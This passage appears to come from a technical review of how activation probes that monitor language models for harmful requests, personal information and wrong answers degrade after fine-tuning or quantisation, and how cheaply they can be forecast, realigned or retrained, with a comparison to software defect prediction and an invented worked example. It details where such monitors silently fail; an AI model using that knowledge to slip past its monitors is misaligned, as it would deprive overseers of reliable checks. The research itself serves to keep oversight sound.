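Reusing an old predictor takes no initial work, but the predictor may miss more failures or raise more false alarms. Repairing it takes computing time, and retraining it requires labels.

Computing is seldom the most demanding part of training a probe. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) needed only 50 labelled questions to find a direction that separates right answers from wrong ones. This took about 250 passes through the model and less than five minutes on a consumer graphics card. In the two models for which they report the comparison, using 100 questions did not improve accuracy. However, their models were small, and they wrote the right and wrong answers into the prompts, so they did not have to grade the models' own answers.

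A team can reuse input labels after a model update, but to get new behaviour labels it has to run the questions through the new model and grade the answers.

### Forecasting which probes will fail

Duan tested whether a team can predict, before running any test prompts through the updated model, how much AUC a frozen probe will lose. He trained several standard algorithms on the results of his 2,520 comparisons. The algorithms' inputs were the model, monitor, update and layer, the probe's performance on the old model, its margin above the minimum standard, and the geometry of the old activations, such as the distance between the class averages.

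Using only the basic facts about model, monitor, update and layer, the forecasts had a rank correlation of 0.67 with the actual changes in AUC, almost as high as the 0.70 they reached with all the inputs. The average error was about 0.025, half the 0.05 drop that Duan counts as large. The forecasts are therefore better for ranking probes by risk than for deciding whether a particular probe is safe.

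Much of this could come from simple averages, since fine-tuning nearly always does more damage than quantisation. Duan therefore compared his predictors with eight lookup tables. One table predicts the average change seen for the same update, layer and monitor. If that combination is missing from the training data, the table uses the average for the largest part of it that is present, such as the same layer and monitor.

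He then left out one update, monitor, type of update or model at a time and predicted the changes for the group he left out. The table gives the average rank correlation within those groups. Duan had decided in advance to count a gain of 0.05 as a success.

| Left out of the training data | Best lookup table | Best trained predictor | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One type of update, such as all QLoRA results | 0.581 | 0.717 | 0.136 |
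| One update | 0.632 | 0.724 | 0.092 |
| One monitor | 0.617 | 0.669 | 0.053 |
| One model | 0.643 | 0.669 | 0.026 |

The trained predictors passed three of the four tests, though they barely passed the one with an unseen monitor. They also had a small advantage, because Duan picked the best combination of algorithm and inputs after seeing the results, and there were more combinations than lookup tables.

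The last row applies to a team that switches to a new model, and there the predictor added little to a table of averages from another model. Duan had only two models, so in each of these tests the predictor was trained on one and tested on the other. Training on more models might give a better result.

Duan proposes using the forecasts to decide which probes to check first. When only 30% of the cases could be checked, following the predicted order found up to 38 percentage points more of the large drops than using a lookup table or a random order.

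However, a team could simply check all four of his monitors without a forecast. Each has at most 300 test prompts, and one pass per prompt gives the activations at every layer, so this takes at most 1,200 passes through the model. A forecast would save more work where each check needs newly graded answers, but all four monitors use input labels, so we don't know whether the forecast would work there. It also predicts only changes in AUC, so it would not predict the false alarms that Shire and Kim found after updates that barely changed the AUC.

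General measures of how much a model has changed don't reliably show whether a predictor still works. Shire and Kim used one that equals 1 when two sets of activations have the same geometry. It was at least 0.993 at every layer between Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, yet the probe's false alarms more than tripled. They also tried a standard statistical test for any change in the distribution of the probe's scores on benign inputs. It flagged 97% of the cases where false alarms had at least doubled or halved, but also 46% of the other cases.

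Predicting whether a probe will fail is even harder for unrelated models. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos report that their probe for mathematical errors failed on GPT-OSS-20B, which tests on other labelled models did not reveal in advance. They leave predicting such failures to future work.

### Repairs that need no labels

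Duan also tested how cheaply a team can repair a probe that has lost accuracy. He put the options in order of cost:

1. Leave the probe as it is.
2. Realign the new activations, using unlabelled texts.
3. Recalibrate the probe's scores.
4. Train a small new classifier on a few labels.
5. Retrain the probe fully.

He tried realignment on 216 combinations of model, monitor, update, layer and training sample. He fitted each map between the new and old activations on one set of prompts and tested the probe on another. In 105 combinations, the probe had not lost enough accuracy to need repair. Realignment repaired the probe in the other 111, so he never needed the more demanding options. Random rotations and maps fitted to mismatched pairs of prompts made the probes much worse, so the repair depended on matching the two models' activations for the same text.

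The standard for success was low. A repair counted as successful if it recovered at least half of the lost AUC or brought the AUC back above 0.70. If a probe's AUC fell from 0.95 to 0.85, raising it to 0.90 would be enough. A probe that fell from 0.85 to 0.69 would pass at 0.71, even though the repair had recovered only an eighth of the loss.

The results Duan reports in detail are much better than this standard requires. After repair, the probes for personal information had AUCs of 0.853 to 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update, and the probes for harmful requests had AUCs of 0.954 to 0.958, compared with 0.951. He gives no such figures for the other two monitors, which account for 33 of the 111 repairs.

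Since realignment always met the standard, the experiment does not show when a team would need labels. The third option could hardly have raised the AUC anyway, because recalibration usually keeps the scores in the same order.

Other evidence on realignment is less favourable. Shire and Kim describe a concurrent study that followed frozen probes through the later training stages of OLMo-3-7B and Qwen3-4B. Realignment closed much of the performance gap between frozen and retrained probes, but sometimes it didn't match retraining, and sometimes it made the probe worse than leaving it unrepaired. In Shire and Kim's own tests, realigned probes often missed the target false-positive rate, so they also need a new threshold.

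They tested an even simpler repair, which was to recalculate the mean and standard deviation on the updated model. The probe standardises each activation by subtracting that mean and dividing by that standard deviation. When they used the probe's original training prompts, half of which were harmful, the false-positive rate was 1.0 to 1.7 times its target. When they used prompts that were 99% benign, as live traffic might be, it was 5 to 24 times the target. This is probably because the old mean lay midway between benign and harmful prompts. Recalculating it on mostly benign traffic moves ordinary prompts to that midpoint, which raises their scores.

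Bakker and Louizos re-encoded their anchors with the updated model. This cut the AUC loss by roughly half for probes that used a single layer of Qwen2.5-7B. For their best probes, which combine several layers, it made little difference in some cases and increased the loss in others, from 0.033 to 0.058 in one case.

Retraining does not always improve a predictor much. Shire and Kim retrained their probes on the updated models, and the median gain in AUC was only 0.002. For those updates, the old probe needed little more than a new threshold. But retraining can improve on the old performance when the signal has become clearer, whereas realignment is meant only to restore it. Wu and Wei found that truth probes trained on later versions of OLMo-3 made fewer errors than probes trained on the base model with the same number of labels.

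None of these label-free repairs can adjust a correctness probe to the new model's mistakes.

### How soon do local labels win?

Software engineers have more evidence on how soon a target can supply enough labels of its own. Turhan and colleagues found that a project with about 100 modules of its own could usually stop using outside data. Shrikanth and Menzies go further. They claim that a team can train a defect predictor on a project's first 150 commits (sets of code changes) and never retrain it, and they call this the "early bird" heuristic.

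Researchers studying 155 popular GitHub projects found that a defect predictor built from 150 early commits did as well as one trained on recent commits or on all past commits. The 150 commits were about 4% of the data and covered less than four months of work. The researchers suggest that this works because most defective commits come early in a project's life. Their later study added 85 less popular projects and found that early commits from another project in the same organisation could also be used to train a predictor for a project with few commits of its own.

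Besides saving resources, keeping a predictor fixed avoids the risk that retraining will change how the same kind of commit is classified from one release to the next. Majumder and colleagues cite a warning that managers lose faith in predictions when the models behind them keep changing.

However, the labels for 150 commits are not ready when the 150th commit arrives. *Cross-Project Online Just-In-Time Software Defect Prediction* (Tabassum, Minku and Feng, 2022) lists the delay between a change and the discovery of its defect for ten open-source projects. The median delay ranged from 14 to 415 days. A team that wants predictions in the meantime has to use a predictor trained on another project, perhaps a bellwether.

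Tabassum and colleagues simulated this situation by replaying each project's history in order. They labelled a change defective as soon as someone linked a bug to it, and clean after 90 days without a bug. They compared predictors trained on local data only, on outside data only, and on both. The outside-only predictor stopped learning when the project began, while the others kept learning. One of the two combined predictors used all the outside changes, and the other used only those that resembled recent local changes with the same label.

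Performance here is the square root of (recall on defective changes × recall on clean changes), and random guessing scores 0.50. The table averages the study's results for one learning algorithm. It leaves out the project JGroups, which started before any outside data existed.

| Period | Local only | Outside only, never updated | Both, all outside data | Both, similar outside data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
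| Start of the project (9 projects) | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Sudden drops (7 projects) | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Stable periods (9 projects) | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

Combining the data helped most at the start and during sudden drops. The measured benefit in these periods is larger than the real one, because the researchers defined both kinds of period by the local predictor's poor performance. About three-quarters of the changes fell in stable periods, defined as those where the local predictor did well, and the combined predictors were still slightly better there.

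The outside-only predictor did worse than guessing in every period. This does not contradict the advice never to retrain, because Shrikanth and Menzies's main result concerns a fixed predictor trained on local data, which Tabassum and colleagues did not test. The two studies disagree more about how much local data is enough. Tabassum and colleagues' local predictor took a median of 1,418 changes to reach its own long-run average, nearly ten times the early-bird figure. Its labels arrived late, and it used 14 features and an algorithm that learns from one example at a time. A simple predictor with two features should need fewer examples.

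Outside data can't replace local data for long. Tabassum and colleagues also tested nine commercial projects with 323 to 1,030 changes each. Over the whole of these projects, every method did worse on average than random guessing. Updating a predictor takes less than 1.5 seconds of computing a day, so the availability of labels is again the limit.

Labels can arrive much sooner for a language model, because a team with reference answers can run a new model on several hundred questions and grade the results the same day. As long as grading is practical, borrowed data is therefore less useful for a correctness probe than for a defect predictor. Alpman and Altun's estimates are consistent with this. They found that a transferred probe was worth between 4 and 57 labelled examples, though their labels did not depend on the model's behaviour.

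### A correctness probe after fine-tuning

Suppose a company uses a language model to answer customers' questions and a linear probe to flag answers that are likely to be wrong. The company has 1,000 graded test questions that it did not use to train the probe. The model gets 20% of them wrong, and the probe has an AUC of 0.80. The company then fine-tunes the model. The table shows the checks in order, with invented results.

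| Check | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Run the test questions through the new model, and see whether the frozen probe still predicts the old model's errors | 1,000 passes, no new labels | AUC 0.70 |
| Realign the activations and repeat | 1,000 other texts through both models, no new labels | AUC 0.79 |
| Have the new model answer 400 of the test questions, and see whether the realigned probe predicts its errors | 400 answers and 400 grades | AUC 0.61 |
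| Train a new probe on these 400 grades, always testing it on questions held out from training | A few minutes of computing | AUC 0.78 |

The first two results show that the signal moved and that realignment recovered it. If the probe detected harmful requests, the company could stop here and use its stored benign prompts to set a new threshold. A correctness probe also needs the third check, because the first two provide no information about the new model's mistakes.

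In this case, the new model also gets 20% of the questions wrong, so its overall accuracy gives no hint of a problem. But only 40 of its 80 errors are on questions that the old model got wrong. Half of the new errors are therefore old errors, as are 40 of the 320 new successes, or one in eight. If the realigned probe can recognise old errors with an AUC of 0.79 but has no other information about the new ones, its AUC on the new errors is

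½ × ⅛ × 0.5 + ½ × ⅞ × 0.79 + ½ × ⅛ × 0.21 + ½ × ⅞ × 0.5 = 0.61

Each term is the share of one kind of pair multiplied by the chance that the probe ranks that pair correctly. Predicting an error wherever the old model made one would give an AUC of 0.69, but that works only for questions the company has already graded.

The company should retrain because of the fourth check, in which a new probe predicts the new model's errors much better than the realigned one does. With 80 errors and 320 correct answers, the margins of error are about 0.06 and 0.07, so a gap of 0.17 is unlikely to be chance. If the realigned probe had scored 0.77, the company could have kept it and set a new threshold. If both had scored about 0.61, it would have needed more labels or a different kind of monitor.

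Suppose customers ask 10,000 questions a month, 2,000 of the answers are wrong, and the company accepts false alarms on 10% of the correct ones, or 800 a month. If the scores follow normal distributions with equal spread, the realigned probe catches about 19% of the wrong answers and the new one about 42%. The new probe therefore catches about 470 more errors each month, using 400 grades that the company has already paid for.

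The 320 correct answers also give a rough threshold for the new probe. By Berlin's rule, the true false-positive rate of a threshold set for 10% could be anywhere from about 6.5% to 13.5%. Grading a small random sample of answers each week would narrow that range and show when the model's errors had changed again.
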